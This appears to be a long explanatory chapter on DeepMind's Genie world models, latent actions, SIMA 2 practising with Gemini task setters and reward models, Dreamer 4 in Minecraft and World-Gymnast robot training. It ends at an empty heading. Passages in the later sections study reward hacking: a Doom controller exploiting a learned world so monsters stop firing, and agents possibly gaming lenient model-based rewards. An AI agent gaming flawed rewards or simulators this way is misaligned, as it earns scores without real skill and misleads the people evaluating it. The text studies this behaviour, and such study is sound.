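Bruce and colleagues collected public videos whose titles suggested 2D platform games, in which a character runs and jumps between ledges. They looked for words such as "playthrough" and excluded titles with words such as "unboxing". This gave them 55 million clips of 16 seconds each, or about 244,000 hours.

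Many clips showed menus or a streamer's face instead of clear gameplay. The team spent about ten hours rating 10,000 videos, trained a small network on the best and worst of them, and used it to filter the rest. That left 6.8 million clips, or about 30,000 hours, an eighth of the original data. When the team compared smaller versions of Genie, the one trained on the filtered clips generated more realistic video than the one trained on the full set.

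### Squeezing a change into eight codes

Genie has three parts. A video tokenizer compresses the frames, a latent action model infers what the player did, and a dynamics model predicts the next frame.

Each frame is 160 pixels wide and 90 high, with three colour values per pixel, or 43,200 numbers in total. The tokenizer divides the frame into 4×4-pixel patches and represents each patch with one of 1,024 codes, so a frame becomes about 920 tokens. Genie's tokenizer learns its codes, whereas Gato's bins for torques followed a fixed rule. An encoder network turns each patch into 32 numbers, the software replaces them with the nearest entry in a codebook, and a decoder network rebuilds the picture from the entries. Training makes the rebuilt frames resemble the originals as closely as possible.

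The tokenizer also uses earlier frames, so a token can reflect how something is moving as well as how it looks. When Bruce and colleagues tried a tokenizer that processed each frame separately, the generated video was less realistic and responded less to actions.

The latent action model makes up for the missing button presses. A latent action is an action code that a model infers from the change between video frames, with no record of which button the player pressed. Training works like this:

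1. An encoder receives all the frames so far and also the next frame. It outputs a short list of numbers.
2. The software replaces those numbers with the nearest of just eight codebook entries. That entry is the latent action.
3. A decoder receives the frames so far and the latent actions, but not the next frame, and tries to produce the next frame.
4. Training adjusts the networks and the codebook to reduce the difference between the decoder's frame and the real one.

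In symbols, with x for frames, a for latent actions, E for the encoder and D for the decoder:

a_t = the codebook entry nearest to E(x_1, …, x_t, x_{t+1})

predicted x_{t+1} = D(x_1, …, x_t, a_1, …, a_t)

The codes are meaningful because there are only eight of them. The encoder receives the frame that the decoder has to produce, so with enough codes it could pass on the whole frame. Specifying the frame's 920 tokens, each with 1,024 possible values, takes up to 9,200 bits, but a choice among eight codes carries only 3. Training therefore pushes the encoder to use those 3 bits for the information that most reduces the decoder's error.

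Suppose the last few frames show a character standing on a ledge while clouds drift past. The decoder can predict the clouds from the earlier frames, so a code for them wouldn't improve its prediction. It can't predict whether the player will go left, go right or jump. In many platform games the view scrolls with the character, so this choice can change most of the screen. If moving left and moving right shared a code, the decoder would have to make one prediction for two very different pictures. Giving each movement its own code removes much of the prediction error.

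Bruce and colleagues found that the codes kept their meanings across different starting pictures. Some corresponded to moving left, moving right, jumping and doing nothing. The training does not strictly require a code to mean the same thing in every game, and the network could in principle use one code for left in forests and for right in caves. But a single meaning is presumably easier to learn. They also trained a smaller model on videos of robot arms, without the recorded actions, and it learned codes for moving the arm down, up and left.

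A latent action describes a visible change, which isn't quite the same as a button press. If a player holds the right button while the character is against a wall, nothing moves, and the encoder will probably choose the code for doing nothing. An unpredictable change that the player didn't cause, such as an enemy turning round, could also influence the choice of code. Eight codes are too few for the controls of a modern 3D game. Bruce and colleagues found that using more codes had some benefit but made the worlds harder to play.

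They also measured how much the codes affected the generated video. For each real clip, they generated one version with the codes inferred from that clip and another with random codes, and compared the fourth frame of each with the real one:

control score = similarity(real frame, frame from inferred codes) − similarity(real frame, frame from random codes)

A model that ignored its action codes would score zero. On platform games, a 2.5-billion-parameter Genie scored 1.91 decibels, the unit of the similarity measure. The score fell to 1.33 when the latent action model used the tokenizer's output instead of the original pixels, which suggests that compression removed some information about movement.

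### Playing a picture

Genie uses the latent action model's encoder and decoder only during training. When someone plays, they choose the codes, and the much larger dynamics model generates the frames. The dynamics model learned from the same clips to predict each frame's tokens from the inferred codes and the tokens of earlier frames.

The player starts a world by supplying a picture, which the tokenizer converts to tokens. The player then picks a number from 0 to 7. The dynamics model begins with all the next frame's tokens blank and fills them in over 25 passes, and the tokenizer's decoder turns the result into a picture. Then the player picks another number. Nobody labels the numbers in advance, so a new player has to try them out to learn what they do.

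Genie has 10.7 billion parameters, of which 10.1 billion belong to the dynamics model. In trials with dynamics models from 40 million to 2.7 billion parameters, each increase in size reduced the prediction error, which gave the team a reason to build the 10.1-billion-parameter model.

The starting picture could be a photograph, a hand-drawn sketch or the output of an image generator, even though Genie had trained only on game videos. In one example, the foreground moved faster than the background, an effect many platform games use to suggest depth. The robot version generated a bag of crisps that changed shape as the arm handled it. These are selected examples, so they don't show how often Genie got such effects right.

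Genie was too slow for normal play. It generated about one frame a second, and the training videos had ten, so ten seconds of play took more than a minute and a half to generate. It also used only the last 16 frames, or 1.6 seconds of play. If a character walked away from a tree for two seconds and then came back, the tree was no longer in those frames, so the model had to generate that spot from scratch.

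### Imitating play without button presses

Latent actions can also help an agent learn from video. Bruce and colleagues tested this in CoinRun, a platform game with generated levels that was almost certainly absent from Genie's training data. They recorded an RL agent that played the game well and used only the video, without the agent's actions.

Genie's latent action model assigned a code to each change between frames. The team then trained a policy to predict the expert's next code from the latest frames. CoinRun needs real button presses rather than codes, so the team used a small number of samples that included the expert's actions to list which actions had occurred with each code. If one code usually accompanied a jump, the agent usually jumped when the policy predicted that code.

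With as few as 200 labelled samples, the agent solved as many levels as an agent trained on the expert's real actions throughout. The list used to translate codes into real actions ignores what is on the screen, so the policy had to learn from the video and the codes when to jump.

This is good evidence that the codes captured the controls of a game new to Genie. But CoinRun belongs to the same genre as the training videos, and its controls are simple. Because the agent played the real CoinRun, the experiment tested the latent action model, not the worlds that Genie generates.

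OpenAI's VPT had learned from unlabelled gameplay video before Genie, but its developers first had to train a network to label the video, using recordings that included real actions. Genie needed such recordings only at the end, to translate its latent actions into real ones. *VideoWorld* (2025) compares Genie with LAPO, which also infers latent actions from video, and with LAPA, which uses them to pretrain vision-language-action models. A robot model like RT-2 could therefore learn something about movement from videos that contain no robot commands.

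### From eight codes to a keyboard

DeepMind released three more versions over the next 32 months, and each came with less technical detail than the first.

| Version | What starts a world | How the player acts | Speed | How long a world lasts | What DeepMind explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genie (February 2024) | A picture | One of eight codes | About 1 frame a second | Memory of 16 frames | The full method |
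| Genie 2 (December 2024) | A picture | Keyboard and mouse | Real time only at reduced quality | Up to a minute, usually 10 to 20 seconds in the examples | An outline of the method |
| Genie 3 (August 2025) | A text description | Moving around, plus typed events | 24 frames a second | A few minutes | Abilities and limits |
| Genie 4 (October 2026) | Text or a picture | Moving around, plus typed changes of many kinds | Real time | A few minutes | Abilities, limits and the role of Gemini |

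Even for the first Genie, DeepMind did not release the training videos or the trained model. It did publish the settings it used and instructions for a small version that can be trained on a single processor in under a week.

*Genie 2* (Parker-Holder, Ball and colleagues, 2024) moved from 2D platform games to 3D worlds. The player uses a keyboard and mouse, and the model has to identify what these inputs control. In a forest scene with a robot, an arrow key should move the robot, not the trees. Genie 2 can also redraw parts of a scene accurately when they come back into view.

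Genie 2 compresses each frame, as the first Genie did, and a large transformer predicts the next compressed frame from the earlier ones and the player's action. The model generates frames by diffusion, which starts with random noise and removes it step by step until a picture remains. It also uses classifier-free guidance, the technique that helped SIMA 1 follow instructions, to make the frames respond more strongly to the player's actions.

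The outline does not explain how Genie 2 learned what each key does. Parker-Holder and colleagues describe the training data only as a large video dataset. The model may have trained on recorded key presses, or learned latent actions first and matched them to keys later. The first Genie learned latent actions because its training videos had no recorded button presses, but the later models may have solved this problem another way.

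Genie 2 made odd mistakes. In one example, a ghost appeared in a garden while the player did nothing, and in another, a character who was supposed to snowboard did parkour instead. The version with the best image quality was too slow to play in real time. DeepMind also trained a faster model to imitate the slower one, a method called distillation, and the faster model ran in real time with lower image quality.

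### Keeping a tree where it was

Genie 3 was DeepMind's first world model to offer real-time interaction as standard. *Genie 3* (Parker-Holder and Fruchter, 2025) reports that the model generates 24 frames a second at 720p from a text description. Engadget's *Google DeepMind's Genie 3 can dynamically alter the state* gives Genie 2's resolution as 360p.

At 24 frames a second, Genie 3 has about 42 milliseconds to generate each frame, which also has to be consistent with a growing number of earlier frames. Its visual memory reaches back as far as a minute, or 1,440 frames, compared with 16 frames for the first Genie. Parker-Holder and Fruchter write that this took major technical breakthroughs, but they don't describe them.

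Genie 3 generates its worlds frame by frame, without the explicit 3D model that ordinary 3D games and some other methods of generating 3D scenes depend on. A game stores the position of every tree, so a tree is still there when the player turns round. In one Genie 3 demonstration, the trees beside a building go out of view and look the same when they return, because the model can still use the earlier frames.

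Generating worlds this way makes consistency difficult because each frame becomes part of the history for later frames, so small errors can build up. A system that generates a whole video at once avoids some of this, but it can't respond to a player. Parker-Holder and Fruchter report that Genie 3's worlds stay largely consistent for several minutes, and they say this ability emerged from training rather than being built in.

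Genie 3 also introduced promptable world events, which are changes a user requests by typing while the world is running, such as rain or a new character. Researchers could use them to confront an agent with something unexpected. The agent's own actions were mostly limited to moving around, and it would not learn to open a door by having a user type that the door opens.

### Gemini plans the events

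The newest version, announced on October 27 in *Genie 4* (Hadsell, Rivas and Qi, 2026), adds sound, including footsteps, crowd noise and speech. It also lets users change more by typing. They can move the camera, alter the weather or bring in new people while the world keeps running.

The biggest design change is the use of Google's Gemini models. According to Google DeepMind's *Genie 4*, a model called Gemini Omni "anchors simulations in real-world appearance and behavior". Other Gemini models interpret the user's requests, plan events and help keep the world coherent.

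Gangwar (2026) reports in *Google's Genie 4 lets you build worlds that sound and move* that Gemini 3.8 Flash breaks a complex request into smaller steps, monitors the scene as Genie 4 generates it, and changes the steps if the user asks for something new. If a user asks for a waiter to drop a tray and for the other diners to react, Gemini might have the waiter stumble first, then the glasses fall and break, and then the diners turn to look. If the user types halfway through that the waiter catches the tray, Gemini has to replace the remaining steps.

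A planner helps because a model that predicts frames only has to make the next frame plausible. The waiter could keep walking plausibly in every frame, so the accident might never happen. The planner's written steps give Genie 4 goals over a longer period.

Genie 4 uses a Gemini planner to plan what should happen in the world, whereas SIMA 2 uses one to plan the agent's next action. The two roles can overlap, as in a Google DeepMind robotics experiment where Gemini 4 Argon wrote a detailed plan for completing a task and Genie 4 received the steps as captions while generating the simulation.

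DeepMind has said much less about how these models fit together inside Genie 4, which may have started from Gemini Omni's weights or may use Omni in some other way. DeepMind also hasn't published a comparison of Genie 4 with and without the planner, so it is hard to tell how much of the improvement comes from Gemini's planning and how much from better frame prediction.

### Two minutes or a few?

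Gangwar reports that Genie 4 can keep a scene consistent for up to two minutes, double Genie 3's limit. Google DeepMind doesn't give that figure on its Genie 4 page and puts the limit at "a few minutes of continuous interaction", nearly the same words Parker-Holder and Fruchter used for Genie 3 more than a year earlier.

The press figure may come from confusing different limits. Genie 3's memory reaches back about a minute, but its worlds stay largely consistent for longer. Google's *Project Genie* introduced an experimental website of that name, where adults in the United States with a Google AI Ultra subscription could create and explore worlds with Genie 3. Google separately limited each world on the site to 60 seconds until November 2026, when it raised the limit to three minutes, according to overfeed.news' *Google DeepMind releases Genie 4 world model to AI Ultra subscribers* (2026).

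Genie 3's "one minute" could therefore refer to its memory or to the limit on the website, and neither measures how long its worlds stay consistent. DeepMind's wording doesn't support the claim that Genie 4's worlds stay consistent for twice as long. They may, but a fair comparison would need to test how quickly each model's worlds change when they shouldn't.

Rivas and Kumar announced in *Genie 4 is now available* (2026) that Google had added Genie 4 to the website on November 18. According to AlternativeTo's *Google opens Project Genie with Genie 4 for AI Ultra users* (2026), the same update gave Genie 3 real-time events. DeepMind had first shown these events more than a year earlier. The public website has therefore lagged behind the research models, so its limits don't reliably indicate those of the research models.

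Google DeepMind lists drift among the weaknesses of Genie 4: objects and visual details can gradually change or disappear. Drift becomes more noticeable as a simulation goes on, after several complex edits, or when the player moves around the scene. An agent would face these same conditions during a long task.

Genie 4 also has trouble simulating complex interactions between users, several independent agents and a shared environment. For now, this rules out using it for self-play, the method that trained AlphaZero and OpenAI Five and one of the most successful ways of training agents from scratch. Chess and Dota 2 apply exact rules to every player's moves, while Genie 4 has to predict the results.

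Genie 4 also struggles with text, which is often legible only if the user included it in the description of the world. SIMA 2 found its way around unfamiliar games partly by reading their menus and on-screen hints, and Genie 4's worlds would often lack usable ones. Genie 4 also can't reproduce real places with perfect accuracy, although Google has added real locations from Street View to Project Genie, according to *Like 2021 with LLMs*, heise online's report on an interview with two of Genie's developers. The interview describes robotics and disaster simulation as the team's main interests, ahead of games. Both need more accuracy than entertainment does. For example, a robot that practises with slightly wrong physics may learn movements that fail in the real world.

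### A pretrained environment

In the agents covered so far, pretraining shaped at most the policy, while programmers wrote the rules of the games, from Breakout to those SIMA 2 plays.

A Genie world has no programmed rule that makes a character fall after jumping. The character falls because characters fell in the videos that the model learned to predict. So the first Genie was already a pretrained model, although it started from random weights and learned only from videos of games or, in a separate version, of robots. Genie 4 also draws on Gemini models, which learned from a far wider range of material.

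It is less clear what in Genie 3 comes from other pretrained models. TechRepublic's *Google DeepMind’s Genie 3 Simulates 3D Worlds for AI Training* reports that it incorporates techniques from Veo 3, DeepMind's video generator. Parker-Holder and Fruchter mention Veo 3 as progress on a related problem but don't say that Genie 3 uses it.

An environment made this way complicates the idea of training from scratch. An agent that started with random weights and trained by RL alone in a Genie 4 world would count as trained from scratch. But much of what it learned about how doors open or how people walk would come indirectly from recordings of the real world and of games, so it would get the benefits of pretraining through its environment.

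If the agent also starts from Gemini, as SIMA 2 does, the agent and its world may share mistakes. Suppose Gemini learned something false from its training data about how liquid leaves a pipette. A Gemini agent might plan the wrong movement, and a simulation based on Gemini might show it working. Playing Breakout could correct DQN's mistakes because the game's rules didn't depend on anything DQN had learned.

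## Can an agent learn inside a generated world?

An agent that learns by practising needs an environment to practise in. DeepMind had to license every commercial game it used for SIMA 2, and the supply of suitable games is limited. Practising on a physical robot is harder still. Sharma, Sun and colleagues (2026) point out in *World-Gymnast* that every attempt takes up an operator's time, wears the machine and carries some risk, and that failures are most frequent early in learning. Engineers can build a software simulator instead, but each new scene takes more work.

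A world model could supply new places to practise on request. Parker-Holder and Fruchter write that Genie 3 makes it possible to train agents in an "unlimited curriculum" of simulated environments. *SIMA 2* traces the larger ambition to one of its authors, Jeff Clune, who suggested in 2019 that an agent could keep learning without end if it had access to every type of environment, and that a neural network could provide them. This is useful only if skills learned in a generated world still work outside it.

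### A learned copy of Doom

The basic method is older than Genie. Ha and Schmidhuber (2018), in *World Models*, trained one network to compress pictures from the shooting game Doom into 64 numbers, and another to predict how those numbers would change after each action. Both learned from 10,000 games played at random. The prediction network then stood in for the game, and a controller with only 1,088 parameters practised dodging fireballs entirely inside it. An evolutionary search adjusted the controller to survive longer. In the real game, the controller lasted about 1,100 time steps on average, above the 750 needed to solve the task. The scenario is simple enough for random play to cover most of what can happen in it. In a game like Minecraft, random play would almost never produce an iron pickaxe, so a world model trained on such play couldn't learn what the pickaxe does. For harder tasks,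 Ha and Schmidhuber proposed letting the agent explore the real environment, retraining the world model on what it found, and repeating the cycle.

### SIMA 2 practises without people

SIMA 2 had learned from human recordings and from tasks that people suggested. DeepMind then tested whether it could improve in an unfamiliar environment with Gemini models doing the work of those people. The loop has four steps:

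1. One Gemini model, the task setter, proposes something the agent can probably do from its current position.
2. SIMA 2 attempts the task.
3. Another Gemini model, the reward model, receives the video and gives the attempt a score from 0 to 100.
4. SIMA 2 trains on the scored attempts, and the cycle starts again.

The reward model scores each attempt using a written rubric that gives credit for completing the task and avoiding unnecessary actions. A score of 50 or more counts as success. DeepMind adjusted the rubric until the scores matched people's preferences between pairs of attempts in a small dataset.

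SIMA 2's earlier reinforcement learning required someone to write a program to check each kind of result. A Gemini model can instead score any task that people can describe in words and see on video, so the training loop can work in almost any environment. But the model's scores can be wrong in ways that are hard to notice.

DeepMind first ran the loop in ASKA, a Viking game it had kept out of SIMA 2's training. ASKA is an ordinary programmed game, so only the feedback came from a model. To isolate the agent's improvement, the team replaced the task setter with a fixed list of tasks, such as gathering berries, putting out a campfire and opening the menu of a workshop hut. SIMA 2 succeeded at fewer than a quarter of them at first. After several rounds of practice, it scored above 50 on every task, and its average score was higher than that of people who had played ASKA for at least several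 hours.

This is a large improvement with no new human demonstrations, but DeepMind tested the agent on the same tasks it had practised. The reward model that trained the agent also scored it. If that model scored, say, walking confidently towards a campfire too highly, the agent could have learned to do that and raised its score without getting better at the task.

Another ASKA experiment provides a partial check. This time the task setter chose the tasks, and was told to focus on skills needed to progress in the game and on whatever the agent was doing badly. The agent struggled, for example, with the crafting menu, which looks quite different from the menus in SIMA 2's training games. Afterwards, a person guided the agent through ASKA's technology tree, the order in which tools and buildings become available. The agent got much further than the original SIMA 2 and built a shelter within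 an hour. The game determines whether a shelter has been built, so a lenient reward model can't explain this result.

*SIMA 2* describes the agent as learning new skills "from scratch" in a new environment. The agent did learn them without demonstrations from that environment. But unlike DQN, which started with no prior training, it already had Gemini's pretraining and had been trained on a large amount of human play and with RL in other games.

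### From city streets to red mushrooms

DeepMind then replaced the game with Genie 3, so a model generated the world as well as the reward. SIMA 2 had trained only in games and research environments, but it could already navigate to landmarks in Genie 3's photorealistic scenes. The team had it practise in generated cities, on tasks such as finding a lollipop in a sweet shop, and kept natural landscapes for testing.

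The agent's scores rose on nearly all the city tasks, often by 25 points or more, and on most of the nature tasks, such as walking to a red mushroom. *SIMA 2* calls this a first preliminary example of an agent learning inside a universal world model.

The improvement in nature is the more important result because the agent can't have memorized the route to a mushroom by practising in a sweet shop. It must have learned something more general, perhaps how to search for an object that is out of view. A 25-point gain is big enough to turn a clear failure into a success, though it doesn't mean the agent succeeded 25% more often.

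The evidence is still narrow. Most of the tasks involved navigation, which Genie 3's worlds handle best. The same reward model again provided both the training signal and the published scores, and this time there was no equivalent of the shelter. Genie 3 also generated the test scenes, so the test wouldn't reveal whether an agent had learned habits that suit Genie 3's images and movement but would be useless in a real forest. Calling Genie 3 a universal world model seems premature when an agent can do little in its worlds besides move around.

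### Diamonds from recorded play

Two months before DeepMind announced SIMA 2, another group at the company took nearly the opposite approach and simulated a single game in much more detail. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) introduced Dreamer 4, an agent that learned to play Minecraft without playing the real game during training. It trained on 2,541 hours of recorded human play, including the players' key presses and mouse movements, which OpenAI had collected for VPT. Hafner and colleagues wanted to learn from recordings alone because a half-trained robot practising in the physical world could be dangerous.

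Dreamer 4 starts as a world model that learns to predict the next frames of a recording from the earlier frames and the player's actions. The team then trains the same network to predict what the player does next when pursuing a given task, such as mining iron ore, and whether the task has been completed. This produces a learned reward and a policy that imitates people.

RL comes last, and takes place entirely inside the world model. Each attempt begins from a moment in one of the recordings. The policy chooses an action, the world model generates what happens next, and the learned reward judges the outcome. Training lowers this loss:

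loss = 0.5 × (average log-probability of worse actions) − 0.5 × (average log-probability of better actions) + 0.3 × (average divergence from the imitation policy)

Lowering the loss makes an action more likely if it led to at least as much reward as the network had predicted, and less likely if it led to less. The last term penalizes moving too far from the way people played.

Hafner and colleagues then tested the agent in the real game in 1,000 hour-long episodes, each starting in a new world with an empty inventory. They compared it with agents that had learned only by imitation. The table gives the percentage of episodes in which each agent obtained an item.

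| Agent | Stone pickaxe | Iron pickaxe | Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| VPT, trained on 270,000 hours of web video | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Imitation, starting from random weights | 53.8 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Imitation, starting from Gemma 3, a pretrained vision-and-language model | 76.7 | 11.2 | 0 |
| Imitation, starting from Dreamer 4's world model | 89.4 | 16.9 | 0 |
| Dreamer 4, with RL inside the world model | 90.1 | 29.0 | 0.7 |

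Dreamer 4's 0.7% success rate means it found diamonds in seven episodes. That is too few to call it reliable, but none of the agents it was compared with found any, and the task is long, taking experienced players about 20 minutes and 24,000 actions. Other agents, including an earlier version of Dreamer, had collected diamonds before, but they had practised in the game itself. Dreamer 4 also had help with planning, in the form of a fixed list of 25 instructions that began with mining logs.

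The iron pickaxe results are better evidence for learning inside a generated world. The last two agents in the table differ only in whether they practised in the world model, and practice raised the success rate from 16.9% to 29%. It also cut the average time to a pickaxe in successful episodes from 17 minutes to just over 13.

Pretraining contributed even more. Imitation worked far better when the network had already learned to predict Minecraft video. This pretraining, on 2,541 hours of recordings, also worked better than Gemma 3's much larger general pretraining on text and images. The comparison slightly favours the world model, because it had trained on all the recordings, while the agents that started from Gemma 3 or from random weights used only the clips relevant to the tasks.

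Dreamer 4's world model is also good enough for people to play. Hafner and colleagues had a person try 16 tasks, such as building a wall or riding a boat, inside several learned versions of Minecraft. The player completed 14 in Dreamer 4's version and five in the next best, Oasis, which tended to fill the scene with large structures after the player had placed a few blocks. The team writes that they couldn't include Genie 3 because it offers only camera movement and one general "interact" button. Dreamer 4's memory covers only 9.6 seconds, and items in the player's inventory sometimes change into something else.

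Training such a model may not require many recordings labelled with actions. When Hafner and colleagues gave the model all the video but the actions for only 100 hours of it, it gained at least 85% of the accuracy that the full set of actions provided. When they withheld every action from the Nether and the End, two regions of Minecraft that look very different from its normal landscape, the model still responded to the controls there about three-quarters as well as one trained with all the actions. The first Genie had to infer its controls from video alone. Dreamer 4's results suggest that a model trained mostly on ordinary video can learn to respond to a real keyboard from a small amount of labelled play.

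### Monsters that never fire

The main objection to training in a generated world is that an agent learns whatever earns reward there, including how to exploit the model's mistakes. In Ha and Schmidhuber's learned copy of Doom, the controller found two tricks that don't exist in the real game. It could move in a way that stopped the monsters from firing, and when a fireball did begin to form, it could sometimes move so that the fireball disappeared.

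A setting called temperature controlled how random the world model's predictions were. The table shows how long controllers survived after training at different temperatures, in time steps out of a maximum of 2,100.

| Temperature | Survival in the world model | Survival in Doom |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

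At the lowest temperature, the controller was almost perfect in the learned world but did slightly worse in Doom than random play, which lasted 210 steps. The monsters in that learned world hardly ever fired, whatever the controller did, so it had nothing to learn from. Raising the temperature added randomness, which brought the fireballs back and made the tricks unreliable. The learned world became harder than the real game, and controllers trained in it did better in Doom, until the temperature got so high that they learned less.

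A high score inside a learned world is therefore poor evidence of skill. Ha and Schmidhuber could find the best temperature because they could test in the real game. Their controller also had an unusual advantage, since it received the prediction network's internal state as well as the compressed picture. SIMA 2 gets only the frames that Genie 3 generates, which probably makes it harder for the agent to find errors in the generated world.

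*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026), from the University of Edinburgh and Stanford, turns the problem into a formal definition. Let T be the real world's rules, T′ the learned version, and J the average total reward that a policy earns. The learned world is exploitable if there are two policies, π and π′, for which

J_T(π) > J_T(π′) and J_T′(π′) > J_T′(π)

A learned world can be exploited if it makes policy π′ look better than policy π when π is better in reality. An agent trained there could end up preferring π′. The paper proves that exploitation is essentially unavoidable when an agent can choose from a sufficiently large range of policies, unless the learned world ranks all the policies correctly or every policy earns the same reward.

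The theorem is a limited objection to training in generated worlds, because one reversed pair of policies is enough to make a world exploitable, even if the difference between them is tiny and no agent would ever learn either. Training in an exploitable world can still produce a better agent, as it did in Doom and Minecraft. The paper also defines a weaker form of exploitation that allows for some error, and derives how far ahead an agent can plan while remaining safe from it. This fits what happens in practice, where errors build up over a long simulation.

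A learned reward creates the same difficulty. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* also proves that any case of exploiting a wrong world corresponds to a case of exploiting a wrong reward in the real one. In Genie 3, both SIMA 2's world and its reward were learned. *Reward as An Agent for Embodied World Models* (2026) gives examples of existing scoring methods rating generated robot videos highly when they violated the task. That research used RL to train the video generator, not an agent, but an agent trained on a video model's scores could exploit the same kind of weakness.

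### Keeping the agent honest

Dreamer 4 penalises the agent for departing from human play, which is one defence against errors in the world model. The model learned from recordings of people playing, so it should be most accurate in situations that players often encounter. The penalty keeps the agent near those situations, but it also makes the agent less likely to discover a good strategy that no one in the recordings used.

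A world model trained only on successful demonstrations becomes biased towards predicting success, according to *WorldGuide* (2026). If every recorded grasp works, the model has no example of a cup slipping and may predict that a clumsy grasp will work too. Hafner and colleagues guarded against this by training Dreamer 4's world model on a general sample of play, and its imitation part on clips in which the player completed a task.

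Researchers can also give less weight to generated attempts that look unrealistic when training the policy. *HaWMPO* (2026) uses a separate network to estimate how reliable each attempt is. The method outperformed earlier ones on LIBERO, a set of simulated robot tasks. The network's designers chose the signs of error it learned to recognize, such as inconsistent depth in the picture, and they acknowledge that these may not cover every type of error.

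*WoVR* (2026) addresses a similar concern, that RL will exploit false successes in the world model. It restricts how RL uses the generated attempts rather than assuming the world model is accurate, and reports higher success rates in LIBERO and on several kinds of physical robot. The results on physical robots are the most convincing answer to this concern, because an agent can't benefit from the world model's errors there.

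### Eggplants in a real sink

Sharma and colleagues give the clearest comparison. Their method, World-Gymnast, takes a vision-language-action model that learned by imitation from recordings of a small robot arm and trains it further by RL inside a video world model. They tested the resulting model on physical arms.

A practice attempt needs only one picture and an instruction. The policy chooses movements, and the world model generates the resulting video for up to 40 steps. GPT-4o, a general model from OpenAI, then decides whether the robot completed the task, for a reward of 1 or 0. The policy makes eight attempts at the same task, and training compares them with one another:

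advantage of an attempt = (its reward − the group's average reward) / the group's standard deviation

If two of the eight attempts succeed, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.46. Each success then has an advantage of about 1.6 and each failure about −0.5, so training makes the movements in the successful attempts more likely. If all eight succeed or all eight fail, the software discards the group because there is nothing to compare.

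The table shows success rates in percent on the real robot. "Extra imitation" refers to a policy that had as much practice in the world model as World-Gymnast but only learned to imitate its successful attempts.

| Task | Original policy | Extra imitation | RL in a software simulator | RL in the world model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open the drawer | 40 | 30 | 34 | 58 |
| Close the drawer | 62 | 60 | 74 | 62 |
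| Put the eggplant in the blue sink | 4 | 10 | 32 | 72 |
| Put the eggplant in the yellow basket | 8 | 17 | 40 | 78 |

On the eggplant tasks, practice in the world model turned a policy that nearly always failed into one that usually succeeded. It made no difference to closing the drawer, where practice in the simulator worked better. The comparison with extra imitation suggests that RL produced most of the gain, since both methods used the same world model.

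The simulator seemed to have an advantage, because its training included digital copies of the four test tasks and World-Gymnast's did not. But the two methods used different rewards, which may explain some of the difference in results. In the simulator, the original policy finished tasks so rarely that a reward of 1 or 0 gave it almost nothing to learn from, and the team had to award partial credit instead. The comparison also covered only four tasks on one type of arm, which is a small sample.

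The result still shows that a policy trained in a generated world can learn skills that work in reality, which SIMA 2's practice in Genie 3 left open. GPT-4o provided the reward in training, but the final scores came from a physical robot, so any errors made by GPT-4o or the world model didn't prevent the policy from learning those skills.

World-Gymnast also shows why a generated world is convenient. The team used an image editor to add clutter to the starting pictures and had a model suggest new instructions for existing scenes. With a physical robot, they would have had to move objects around a table for every variation. They could also start practice from a picture of the scene the robot faced at test time.

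None of this involved training from scratch. Sharma and colleagues write that this kind of RL needs a reasonably competent policy to start from, and theirs came from a pretrained model and human demonstrations. The world model had also learned from robot recordings. Practice helped a great deal, but only after pretraining and imitation had made some successes possible.

Similar projects are becoming common. *Learning Transferable Dynamics Priors from Action to World Modeling* (2026) describes a shift from trying out learned simulators on standard benchmarks to using them to improve policies for real robots. The survey *World Model for Robot Learning* (2026) lists planning, testing and generating data among their other uses.

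Testing a policy in a world model may be easier than training one there. Researchers run a finished policy in the world model, record how often it succeeds, and compare that with its success rate on a real robot. *Robotic Video World Models* (2026), another survey, describes a growing number of such studies, which often report the correlation between the two rates. A high correlation means the world model can help researchers pick the best of several policies, even if it overestimates all of them. A policy that never trained in the world model has also had no chance to learn the world model's errors.

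### Elephants on the road

Generated worlds could let self-driving cars practice for events too rare or dangerous to stage. According to heise online, the self-driving car company Waymo uses the model behind Genie to simulate situations such as a tornado or an elephant on the road. The heise report gives no figures for how this has affected Waymo's cars, so it is evidence that the company finds generated worlds useful, but it doesn't show how well driving skills learned in them transfer to real roads.

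Parker-Holder told heise online that world models have the most potential for teaching robots to deal with unpredictable human behaviour, once the robots can grasp objects and walk reliably. That would require accurate simulations of people, which are probably harder to check than simulations of a drawer. According to NYU Tandon, Togelius was open-minded about SIMA 2's potential for robotics and said that "the real world is both harder and easier than video games."

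As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have reported training an agent in Genie 4, possibly because Google DeepMind had announced it less than six weeks earlier. Hadsell and colleagues list creating worlds where agents like SIMA can learn new skills as a future application. They also describe an early robotics experiment, but give no results for a robot that learned from it.

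## Did the leading AI systems become agents by the same route?

The strongest general AI systems of late 2026 are language models that work as agents in software, mathematics and research. Their developers pretrain a network on text and other material. They then train it by RL on tasks with verifiable rewards, much as DeepMind did in the last stage of SIMA 2's training. But the RL tasks for these language models mostly involve code repositories, maths problems and office software, and few if any involve 3D games.

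### Sixteen attempts at a missing function

Programming suits this kind of training because software can check the result. *Introducing Composer 2.5*, an article by the code editor company Cursor about its coding model, explains one way to produce training tasks. An AI agent takes a working codebase with many tests and deletes one feature, leaving the rest functional. The model in training has to write the feature again, and the tests provide the reward.

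Suppose the deleted feature is a function that finds the median of a list. The median of 3, 1 and 2 is the middle value, 2. The list 4, 1, 3, 2 has two middle values, so its median is halfway between them, at 2.5. Training on this task could go as follows:

1. The model receives the codebase and makes 16 separate attempts. They differ because the software samples each token at random, using the model's probabilities.
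2. The software runs the tests. Four attempts pass and get a reward of 1. Twelve return a wrong answer for lists of even length and get 0.
3. The average reward is 0.25. The formula used in World-Gymnast, which compares each attempt with its group, gives each success an advantage of about 1.7 and each failure about −0.6.
4. Training makes the tokens in the four successful attempts more likely and those in the other twelve less likely.

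Nobody shows the model a correct function, and the reward doesn't identify which line caused a failure. DQN had the same problem in Breakout. Cursor reports that a single attempt can take hundreds of thousands of tokens, so one bad step hardly affects the final reward.

Cursor therefore added feedback on particular mistakes. If the model tries to use a tool that doesn't exist, the software goes back to that point, inserts a reminder listing the available tools, and records how the reminder changes the model's probabilities. Training then moves the model towards the changed probabilities without the reminder.

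### DeepSeek-R1 and R1-Zero

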